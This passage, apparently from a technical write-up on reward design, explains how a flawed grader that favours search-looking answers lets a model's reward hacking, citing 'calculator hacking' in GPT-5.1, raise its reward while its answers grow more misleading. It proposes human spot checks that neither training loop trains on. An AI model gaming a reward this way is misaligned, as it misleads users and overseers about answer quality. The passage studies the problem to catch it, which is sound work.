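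The most serious limit is that the outer loop relies on the task reward being correct. Suppose the task reward comes from a grader that scores answers higher when they seem to be based on a web search. Calculator hacking, as in GPT-5.1, would then raise the task reward, and the outer loop would increase the weight of a browser bonus even though the answers had become more misleading. Training on the task reward alone would have the same flaw, but the learned weight would make it worse. To catch this, the designer needs a measure that neither loop trains on, such as human checks of a sample of answers against the sources they cite.
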